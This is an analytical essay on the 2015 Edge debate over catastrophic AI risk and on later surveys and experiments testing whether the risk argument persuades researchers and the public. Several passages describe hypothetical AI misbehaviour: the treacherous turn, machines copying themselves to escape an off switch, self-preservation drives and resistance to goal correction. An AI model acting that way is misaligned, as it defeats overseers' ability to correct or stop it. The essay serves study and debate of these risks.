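Davis's last objection was that ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that manipulates people must understand what they consider moral, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to act on that understanding. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and telling the machine: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He meant this only as a minimum that would prevent extermination and slavery. He preferred it to Bostrom's hope that a machine would find a better morality, since a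 machine that thought for itself might decide that people are vermin.

MIRI repeated the distinction between understanding a motive and sharing it, and added that developers can more easily see whether a machine's vision is improving than whether its ethics are. Poor vision also makes a machine less powerful, while bad ethics may not, so ordinary engineering would tend to fix the vision and leave the ethics. This seems the strongest reply to Davis, because it doesn't require ethics to be harder than vision. The performance of language models has since supported his view of how well a machine can learn what people consider moral. But relying on his dead advisers is less simple than he thought. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that decided for itself what was moral, but in 1700 many admired people saw nothing seriously wrong with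 slavery.

Defenders of the book disagreed about whether Davis had misread it. MIRI said that several of Davis's restatements of Bostrom's claims were stronger than the claims themselves. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, written by someone who found the subject important but had little connection with MIRI, concluded that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book. The disagreement suggests that the book's length had not made its central argument clear to every careful reader.

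It also didn't change the minds of some leading researchers. A year after Davis wrote his review, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that one of them compared the worry to concern about overpopulation on Mars, and that the technology critic Jaron Lanier said the debate was really about religion. Davis was less dismissive. He thought an off switch would be easy to build, perhaps as a small grenade inside the robot that the machine could neither find nor block. The obvious problem is the treacherous turn, because a switch is useless if nobody has a reason to press it until the machine has copied itself elsewhere. But Davis also accepted that something could always go wrong, and he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, which is more than any of the Edge contributors concerned about risk asked for.

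## Why most fellow contributors did not share the concern

Contributors to the Edge collection submitted their responses without seeing anyone else's, according to Omohundro, so those who were unconcerned were reacting to earlier versions of the argument rather than to the risk-concerned essays in the collection. For most of them this probably meant Hawking's remark, which Brockman's prompt quoted, and for fewer it meant Bostrom's book, which Davis had read in full before disagreeing with it. Some had also taken part in "The Myth of AI", Edge's conversation of late 2014. According to MIRI, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, cited the arguments in that conversation as "broadly representative" of the objections it had seen.

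### Counting the computer scientists

MIRI's guide to the 32 computer scientists' essays offers a manageable sample. Rob Bensinger, who compiled it, chose excerpts about the motives of AI systems and the likely outcomes, but he did not sort the essays by attitude, so the count below is new. A contributor "fears" a catastrophe if they write that machines beyond human control, or with the wrong goals, could do grave harm to humanity. A contributor "dismisses" it if they call the fear unfounded or exaggerated, or expect such machines to turn out friendly. Everyone else goes in the last row, including people who worry only about other harms, such as lost privacy.

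| Attitude | Number | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Fears catastrophe | 7 | Bongard, Dietterich, Hillis, Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn, Yudkowsky |
| Dismisses it | 12 | Brooks, Draves, Gershenfeld, Hassabis and his co-authors, Helbing, Kosko, Krause, Norvig, Poggio, Rafaeli, Schank, Wissner-Gross |
| Does not discuss it | 13 | Anderson, Bach, Christian, Gelernter, Hearst, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Lloyd, Martin, O'Reilly, Pentland, Schneier, Sejnowski, Shanahan |

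Twenty-five of the 32 essays do not express the concern, but only 12 reject it. Brockman had also asked about civil rights, feelings and government, and many contributors wrote about other subjects.

Unlike the definition of a risk-concerned contributor, the first row doesn't require a call for new research, so it includes Dietterich, who thought the danger was easy to prevent. It also includes the roboticist Joshua Bongard, who feared only one of the three kinds of machine he described, the kind that people command to "survive, reproduce, and improve". Without these two, the row would have five names. Four of the seven advised MIRI or worked there, and only three of the other 28 essays express the fear. People who already fear a catastrophe are likely to advise an institute that works on preventing one, so MIRI need not have persuaded any of them.

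The count is rough because it rests largely on excerpts, and Bensinger warned that none was meant to summarize a whole essay. Norvig's excerpt, for example, leaves out his agreement with part of Russell's argument. Checking the full essays would make the numbers more reliable, especially in the last row, where a contributor may have discussed catastrophe in a passage Bensinger did not choose.

According to a February 2016 review that Edge reprints among its press notices, few of the book's contributors were as pessimistic as Hawking, but most wanted people to think about living with the new machines.

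### A long wait

Pinker wrote that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been". He answered stories like Russell's about Rutherford by pointing out that experts have denied advances that soon happened, but have also promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities that never came. Experts do err in both directions, but that should make people unsure of the date, as Bostrom was, and gives them no special reason to think it distant.

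Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, had a better reason to expect a long wait. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it has the competence a person would need for that task. Someone who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, and would know at once that a grotesque collage of baby parts was not a baby. The algorithms of 2014 could produce the label, but they could locate the baby only roughly, which made them useless for telling a robot where to hold a baby's bottle. They might well have labelled the collage a baby too. Brooks compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives will arrive soon.

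Two of the contributors who were concerned about risk addressed the question of timing. Yudkowsky denied that sixty years' notice of an alien arrival would be a reason to relax, and Tegmark wrote that people should start on the questions now because they are hard. Both could accept everything Brooks said about the algorithms of 2014 and still hold these views.

They did not address a more awkward consequence of his view. If general competence depends on science nobody has done yet, researchers can't know much about the machine they are trying to make safe, and early work may go into the wrong problems. Bostrom answered that early money would at least bring talented people into the field. That is a reason to fund some work, but a weaker one than having a known problem and a known method for solving it.

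Brooks also claimed more than his argument supports. He wrote that "we really have no idea" how hard it would be to give deep learning a proper grasp of space, or how long it would take. Yet he was sure that people were grossly overestimating what machines would do in the next few decades, and that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". The history he recounted gives little reason for such confidence, because it includes two cases in which experts underestimated the technology. Many researchers had been certain that backpropagation, the method behind deep learning, had no future, and few specialists in 2009 would have predicted how well machines could label images in 2014.

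### Table saws and fail-safes

Pinker thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. Doing so would take the same common sense that engineers had applied to food processors, table saws and space heaters, with no need for a new moral philosophy. He argued that a machine would endanger people in pursuit of another goal only if it arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. Since progress was slow, he expected "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations".

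This claim is about how engineers learn, and it would hold even if AGI were only ten years away. Suppose engineers build ten versions of a machine, each a little more capable than the last, and each has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a certain fault while people can still correct it. The chance that none of the ten reveals it in time is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Small steps help, because if the same progress comes in two large steps, the chance of missing the fault rises to 64 per cent.

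Ordinary engineering methods can't help with a fault that weak versions of a machine never show, such as the one in Yudkowsky's example of a machine that maximizes the smiles it detects. Pinker did not consider such faults. The most important disagreement between the two sides is probably over how common they are, since that determines whether ordinary engineering is enough.

Unlike the machines in Omohundro's argument, a table saw also has no model of its own off switch. In a later article for Scientific American, Russell complained that people who say we can just "switch them off" assume a superintelligent machine would not think of that. His complaint applies to a machine that is already superintelligent. Pinker could reply that engineers would have seen less capable machines interfere with their switches long before anyone built one.

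Tallinn also appealed to common sense, but his example came from nuclear research. He wrote that nuclear scientists had moved on from making fusion more powerful to working out how to contain it, and that nobody calls this "nuclear ethics". Unlike makers of table saws, who can learn from injuries, the Manhattan Project's physicists had to rule out disaster before their first test. Tallinn and Pinker both expected sensible people to take precautions, but they disagreed about whether AI allows a second try.

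Pinker compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing software beforehand, and people still argue about how much of that work was necessary. If the comparison holds, it is at least as good a reason to prepare as to stay calm.

He treated malice separately. An evil genius who wanted to release destructive robots would need technical brilliance, a desire for pointless murder, and a competent team that kept the secret. The plan would also have to escape detection and bad luck. If each of these five conditions had one chance in ten, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. This is a reasonable answer to Omohundro's worry about people who give machines harmful goals, if those people are lone villains. It is less reassuring about Wilczek's armies, which already have the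 teams and the money and don't need to hide. It doesn't address accidents, because someone can write down the wrong utility function by mistake, without any conspiracy.

### Problems that cleverness can't solve

Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, objected that Good's intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. The smartest person is not always the most successful. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would also have failed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, also shows that for a wide class of problems, no amount of cleverness makes up for a lack of computing power.

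These limits also apply to people, and a machine that competes with people only needs to do better than they do. No computer can work through every possible chess game, but Brooks noted that dozens of programs on ordinary laptops ranked higher than any human player ever had. Of the Edge contributors, Dietterich came closest to answering Norvig when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would need simplifying structures to get around intractable problems. None of the main risk-concerned essays argues that such shortcuts exist for the problems that matter in a struggle for control, such as persuading people or predicting governments. Norvig's example of the Middle East is therefore well chosen, since many clever people have made less progress on politics than on chess.

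The rest of Norvig's essay is closer to Russell's than the excerpt in MIRI's guide suggests. He described a system that maximizes expected utility and accepted that "if we describe the wrong desires" we get the wrong results. He only denied that this problem is special to AI. The framers of the US Constitution specified their desires wrongly by allowing slavery, he wrote, and correcting the error took the 13th amendment and over 600,000 lives. He added that designers of stock markets let speculators create bubbles. He advised designing all such mechanisms carefully, whether or not they contain AI.

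The Constitution is a troubling example to offer as reassurance. Americans took more than seventy years and a civil war to abolish the slavery it had allowed, because the people who benefited were powerful and fought to keep it. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable machine with a wrong goal would also resist correction, possibly with more success. Norvig was right that badly chosen goals are an old problem, but he also needed to show that people could correct a machine's goal at least as easily as a country's laws, and he didn't.

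### Sums, screwdrivers and kidneys

Several contributors thought the fear rested on a mistake about what a computer is. Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, made the most technical argument. *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* (Kosko, 2015) examined two popular methods. K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups, dates from at least the 1960s, and backpropagation dates from the 1970s or earlier. Kosko described both as special cases of a standard statistical procedure that climbs a "hill of probability" in small steps and usually stops at the top of the nearest hill. He concluded that algorithms consisting mainly of additions and multiplications are not likely to "suddenly wake up one day and take over the world".

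None of the contributors' arguments for concern depended on machines becoming conscious, and Russell had already set consciousness aside in the comment that FHI quotes. Kosko added that the results of hill climbing involve no more thinking than "calculating some sums and then picking the biggest sum", which is almost exactly what an expected-utility maximizer does. Kosko meant to play down the idea of machine intelligence, but the off-switch example requires only a machine that does this kind of calculation.

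Kosko's point about the nearest hill is more interesting than his conclusion. Suppose the smile-maximizing machine changes its behaviour a little at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the number of smiles it detects. It might move from telling jokes to helping people. But it would never start manufacturing tiny faces, because it would first have to spend years on nanotechnology while detecting fewer smiles. A machine that acted this way would be much safer than Yudkowsky's. But Kosko was describing how engineers train a network, and a network trained in small steps can still plan ahead when it acts. A chess program, for example, gives up its queen, which makes its position worse for the moment, when its search finds a win several moves later.

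Kosko and Brooks were both unworried, but they also disagreed about where progress came from. Brooks thought that deep learning depended "critically" on new scientific innovations, which would make progress hard to predict. Kosko credited faster computers and saw no fundamentally new algorithms. He offered this as a reason for calm, but if he was right, machines would keep improving for as long as chips did, and the need for new discoveries would no longer be the main reason to expect a long delay.

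In a reply posted on his blog Rough Type (2015), the writer Nicholas Carr expected machines to "continue to do the bidding of their human programmers". Another contributor wrote on Edge that people fear AI because they compare it to themselves, and that a better comparison would be a powerful, versatile screwdriver, which nobody worries will overthrow its master. The machine Yudkowsky describes has no wish to overthrow anyone either, and Carr's phrase could mean doing what people specified or doing what they wanted. The screwdriver comparison suits software that waits for each instruction, but it fits less well as people give machines longer tasks to carry out alone.

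In *Nano-Intentionality*, Fitch (2015), a cognitive biologist at the University of Vienna, argued that computers don't think at all. Living cells rearrange their own molecules in response to events. A neuron involved in learning grows or withdraws connections, so experience physically changes the brain. Silicon chips are rigid, so the symbols inside them aren't about anything until a person interprets them, and a computer "knows" only what its makers know. On this view, a machine has no goals of its own and so can't rise up to pursue them.

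The physical contrast is less sharp than Fitch suggests. A chip keeps its shape, but a learning program changes the numbers stored in its memory, and those numbers determine what it computes next. Events can therefore alter a machine's future behaviour even if Fitch is right that its symbols have no meaning of their own, and the machine can succeed at a task without understanding it, as a chess program does when it wins.

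Fitch also thought people were in danger. He feared a "catastrophic system failure" from many small bugs in interconnected machines to which people had lazily handed their responsibilities, and he saw the global financial crisis as a foretaste. He thus accepted that machines with no understanding can cause a catastrophe. He disagreed with Russell about the cause, which he expected to be bugs rather than competence, and only competence would make a machine hard to stop.

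In *Thinking From The Inside Or The Outside?*, Matthew Lieberman (2015), a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished two meanings of thinking. From the outside, anything that turns inputs into useful outputs thinks, including calculators and even kidneys. From the inside, thinking is an experience, and Lieberman was not confident that machines would ever have it. He called anything without that experience "a glorified calculator". He wasn't very worried about machines that look like Arnold Schwarzenegger and plan to eliminate people.

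A machine's behavior can harm people whether or not it feels anything. Lieberman did offer one practical reason why experience might matter. Whether a thought feels boring or rewarding affects what we think about next, so a machine without feelings might lack the motive to pursue anything for long. But in reinforcement learning, numerical rewards direct a machine's behavior in the same way, whether or not it has feelings. Baumeister's claim that machines don't want anything is a better version of this objection because it is directly about goals.

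### Loans before superintelligence

Some contributors thought that other dangers deserved attention first. In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) imagined an algorithm that has learned from millions of small consumer loans and picks good borrowers better than people can. Nobody can tell a rejected applicant what to change next year, or tell an executive whether the system, which works well in Britain, will work in Brazil. If its owners give it a few thousand complicated business loans instead, it quickly starts to fail, and they may not notice when it has left its "comfort zone". Kleinberg and Mullainathan allowed that we may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but wanted us to worry first about machines that make decisions they "don't have the intelligence to make".

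This worry has much in common with the risk argument and does not deny it. An algorithm trained on British loans and used in Brazil meets cases that its examples did not cover, and Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong in the same way. But the loan system gets worse at its job in unfamiliar cases, so somebody will eventually notice the bad loans, while Yudkowsky's machine gets better at pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

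Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggested that people may not need to understand a machine's every step if they can develop "a robust sense for when to trust" it. That would work for a loan system, whose record is reliable evidence, but a good record would be misleading if the machine were planning Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. Russell's response on Edge offers the best compromise, since household robots would need value alignment long before anyone built a superintelligence.

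Other contributors had different priorities. Norvig's "most serious concern" was that machines would displace workers within years, when earlier revolutions had taken generations. The software designer Kai Krause found a machine takeover "laughable" and worried about insurers, drug companies and armies using AI. No contributor estimated how much good an extra researcher would do on one problem compared with another. But Bostrom called the field he wanted to enlarge "tiny", so a modest increase would have taken little away from work on loans or jobs.

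### Three explanations of disbelief

A few contributors tried to explain why people reason badly about the subject. Bostrom blamed unfamiliarity with recent work and a tendency to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché. One example from the same collection is *Irrational Machines and Humans* (Provine, 2015), by Robert Provine, who studies behaviour at the University of Maryland. It opens with "Fear not the malevolent toaster, weaponized Roomba, or larcenous ATM." Provine expected people to prevail through cunning, deception and unpredictability, which he thought would confuse less flexible opponents. Bostrom's book describes a machine that wins by deceiving people, so Provine either hadn't come across the idea or didn't think it worth answering.

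The best sceptics had already met the argument for catastrophic risk and weren't convinced, though some may only have skimmed it. Norvig quoted Good, cited Bostrom's speed superintelligence and described expected utility correctly. Brooks and Krause had contributed to the same 2014 conversation as Russell. Pinker mentioned a machine that puts energy ahead of human safety and gave a reason for not fearing it.

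Both sides used clichés. Hillis wrote that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power", and Pinker's reply about alpha males applies directly to that description.

Tallinn thought AI safety had been harder to popularize than biosafety because people have "rather poor intuitions" about non-human minds. He added that AI is a "meta-technology" that can develop further technologies, which complicates any analysis. In *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?*, the psychologist Christopher Chabris (2015) offered an explanation for such intuitions. He started from Theory of Mind, the human ability to work out what other people know and want, which people apply so readily that they see love and betrayal in films of moving triangles and squares. People have no matching "Theory of Machine", and most find it hard even to work out which way the last in a row of gears will turn. They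 therefore think about a thinking machine by asking what they would do if they were one.

This is plausible, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. Someone who imagines a machine as a person may fear its ambition, or may trust it not to do anything as senseless as covering the universe with paper clips. Tallinn used poor intuitions to explain why too few people worried, while the contributor with the screwdriver used nearly the same idea to explain why too many did. Chabris took no position on catastrophe.

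He also wrote that people need years of formal education to appreciate even the basics of how machines work. If a lack of such knowledge were the main cause of disbelief, most computer scientists should share the concern. In the count above, only seven of 32 essays express it, and four of those came from people connected with MIRI. Knowing how present machines work may be little help in imagining much stronger ones, but that doubt also applies to the computer scientists who were worried.

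### What the evidence of 2015 supported

The sceptics may have judged well given what they knew. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studies how children learn, observed on Edge that translation programs could not answer basic questions about the text they had just translated. He thought evolution had given people innate assumptions that let them make sense of the world from little data, and that bigger data sets were not helping researchers understand those assumptions. He saw no appreciable progress towards machines with common sense. Brooks's photograph and the loan algorithm supported the same conclusion. In 2015 the leading systems were narrow and brittle, and nobody could point to one that had disabled its off switch to finish a task.

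On that evidence, it was reasonable to think AGI was a long way off. Aguirre thought so too but still wanted people to prepare. To conclude that nobody need prepare, a sceptic also had to believe that early work would be useless or that engineers would find the faults in time. Pinker argued that engineers would. Most of the others who dismissed the danger argued only that AGI was far off or that computers don't really think.

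Marcus's observation was accurate about the machines of 2015 but predicted the next decade poorly. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions about what people meant. His view was reasonable at the time, since his evidence was real and few of the worried contributors had predicted anything different. Objections that relied on the weakness of current machines are now much less convincing. Pinker's argument from feedback has held up better because it could still apply as machines improved, provided that weak machines showed the faults of strong ones.

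## Surveys and experiments on whether the argument persuades

Bostrom blamed disbelief on unfamiliarity with recent work, but at least two other explanations are possible. A 700-word essay may be too short to convince anyone, or sceptics may understand the argument and reject it because they expect a different kind of future. If the essays are too short, a longer treatment should persuade people whom a short one doesn't. If the problem is unfamiliarity, people should change their minds soon after they encounter the argument. If sceptics expect a different kind of future, many will remain sceptical after hours of reading and debate.

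Nobody seems to have tested the 2015 essays themselves, but researchers have repeatedly tested something close to one of them.

### Russell's argument in 170 words

In November 2014, two months before the Edge responses appeared, Russell commented on "The Myth of AI". FHI quotes this short comment, in which he discussed mismatched utility functions and machines that protect themselves and gather resources. He also warned about objectives that leave out some of the variables. He compared the result to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

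For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, showed machine-learning researchers an excerpt from this comment. The excerpt is about 170 words long, a quarter of the average Edge response, and unlike Russell's 2015 essay, it includes instrumental subgoals. AI Impacts asked the researchers whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is.

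Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. AI Impacts repeated the questions about Russell's argument in the same words in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which received 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers contacted (17 per cent).

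| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the argument point at an important problem?** | | |
| Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% | 24% |
| A very important problem | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| **How valuable is it to work on it today?** | | |
| Much less valuable than other problems | 22% | 10% |
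| Less valuable | 41% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% |

In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Many must have given both answers. Only about a quarter thought the problem easier than others in the field, so doubts about its difficulty don't explain this. Respondents could accept Russell's argument and still think the work could wait, much as Brooks and Pinker did.

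Most of the specialists surveyed accepted the point after reading 170 words. They already knew what a utility function was, but for them at least, this is evidence against lack of space being the main obstacle to persuading them. They seem to have needed a reason to start now, and a contributor with 700 words had room to add one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used part of their essays to give such a reason, and Russell used the story of Rutherford and Szilárd.

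The same survey suggests that some parts of the case are less persuasive than others. It presented a brief argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents thought this argument likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely. The two questions differ, because it is easier to call a problem important than a prediction probable. Still, the contributors who wrote about goals and left out the intelligence explosion probably chose the part their colleagues would accept more readily.

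### What the survey can't show

Everyone who answered the questions about Russell's argument had just read it. The 70 per cent may therefore include people who already agreed, people the excerpt convinced, and people who found it easier to say yes than no. Three of the five answers offered for the question about importance begin with "Yes".

To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show the excerpt to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and then ask everyone a question that makes sense without it, such as the survey's general question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. If 60 per cent of the readers and 50 per cent of the others wanted this research to have higher priority, the excerpt would have persuaded about one reader in ten. If both figures were 60 per cent, it would have persuaded nobody on balance, even if many readers called the problem important.

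Self-selection among respondents is a smaller worry. Grace and colleagues did not mention the survey's subject in their invitation, which made it harder for people with strong views about AI risk to select themselves. They also compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not replied. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for those who had not replied. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. The comparison can't rule out a difference in opinions, because they could not measure the opinions of people who did not reply.

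The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2022 one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that this would happen because people failed to control AI, even though that is only one way it could happen. Survey results can also be disputed. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled AI researchers in 2016, and an article about the results claimed that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and a co-author replied that Russell had answered the poll himself and that his response had been "completely misconstrued". They argued that the poll's results were consistent with those Bostrom had cited.

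### Eight years of answers

The share of AI researchers who called the problem Russell describes very important, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a share of 54 per cent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Most respondents to that survey thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on.

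A belief that powerful AI was getting closer doesn't explain the rise very well. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecast of when machines would probably outdo people at every task barely moved, from 2061 to 2059. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the forecast moved up to 2047, but the share who took Russell's problem most seriously fell slightly. The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022. Each survey reached different people in a fast-growing field, so the results may have changed because newcomers held different opinions, without anyone changing their mind.

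AI Impacts published a fourth round of its survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives a response rate of 10 per cent, with 1,580 respondents analysed. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 per cent, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research. Powerful AI with badly set goals, the item closest to Russell's problem, substantially or extremely concerned 46 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for AI that makes false information easier to spread.

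Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible because many researchers find a danger credible when someone presents it but seldom raise it themselves. This is a reason not to count the 13 computer scientists who did not discuss catastrophe in their Edge essays as opponents of the argument.

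### Does knowing the literature make people worry?

Each side in this debate tends to think the other is uninformed. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers what people who worry about AI most often misunderstand, and 74 answered. The most common answer, given by 13 researchers, was that worried people underestimate how far away AGI is. Eleven said that worried people wrongly expect AI to control humans or come into conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction.

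*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested Bostrom's explanation more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Most respondents to Field's survey knew little of the safety vocabulary. Sixty-three per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the claim that almost any goal leads to the same subgoals, or knew it only by name. Field overstates the gap in his abstract, where he writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the term. In his results, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

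People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

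Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern may come first. A person's job can also lead to both concern and familiarity. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge. They strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and the standard deviation of familiarity in the whole sample was 1.3, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred or so people.

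Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. An essay for non-specialists can therefore do without the technical vocabulary. Omohundro explained the drives in ordinary words, so his readers could follow him without knowing the literature.

### A test with a comparison group

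Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer than any of the surveys to testing an Edge essay. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. One reading, Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", appears to come from the same 2014 Edge comment that AI Impacts had used. Another came from an essay by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about several technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

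Participants found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. It seems people can think a short text is good without changing their views much.

The experiment was too small to rule out a small change in readers' views. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each reading. If answers vary as much as they did before the reading, a simple comparison between two groups of that size will reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Measuring each person twice makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a change of a quarter of a point, which would matter for an essay with many thousands of readers.

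Russell's good reception fits earlier interviews. Vael Gates spoke to around 100 AI researchers in 2022 and, as Field reports, found that they preferred material by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. This suggests that computer scientists would prefer Russell's essay to Bostrom's, but it doesn't show what the psychologists, artists and biologists who also wrote for Edge would prefer.

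### Eighty hours with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of why people disagree about the danger from AI. The institute recruited 22 people with opposing views. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or related risks, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The project ran in April and May 2023 and followed a larger 2022 tournament that had revealed the disagreement.

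The participants read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, whereas an Edge essay takes about three minutes to read.

Both groups changed their estimates little. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned participants still thought a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded, in an article that Ethical Psychology reposted, that differences in information or exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, because so much exposure would otherwise have changed more minds.

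The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are almost exactly the abilities that Omohundro's drives would lead a machine to use. The participants expected one of the strongest cruxes to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

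No single question could do much more, because a consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and gives the evaluators a 10 per cent chance of finding such an AI. Even if all of the risk lies in that case, the sceptic's estimate after the finding can be no higher than 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2 per cent. Anyone who gives the finding the same chance and would raise their estimate to 10 per cent after it should already put the risk at 1 per cent or more.

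The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this agreement one of the study's most thought-provoking results. These outcomes go beyond extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the estimates for 2100. Still, they give some support to Rees, who wrote in 2015 that the disagreement about AI was basically about timescales. FRI traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an unusual prediction needs.

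The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study is the best evidence that the disagreement goes deeper than unfamiliarity or lack of space. However, it included only 22 people, whom FRI chose because they disagreed, and many had already defended their estimates in the earlier tournament. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has a subtitle about the limits of this kind of collaboration. The result suggests that no essay, and perhaps no book, would have persuaded Pinker or Brooks, who had settled views on the pace of technology. A reader who had never thought about the subject could be much easier to persuade.

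### Readers with no settled view

The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) was already far more worried than AI researchers before anybody spoke. Its average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical of the public. Edge's readers came for a collection on thinking machines in general, so the worried essays probably reached more people who had not made up their minds.

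The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied a broader public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks. If a headline can do that, a 700-word essay should also be able to raise concern among non-specialists, though the effect may not last and readers can become worried without understanding the argument.

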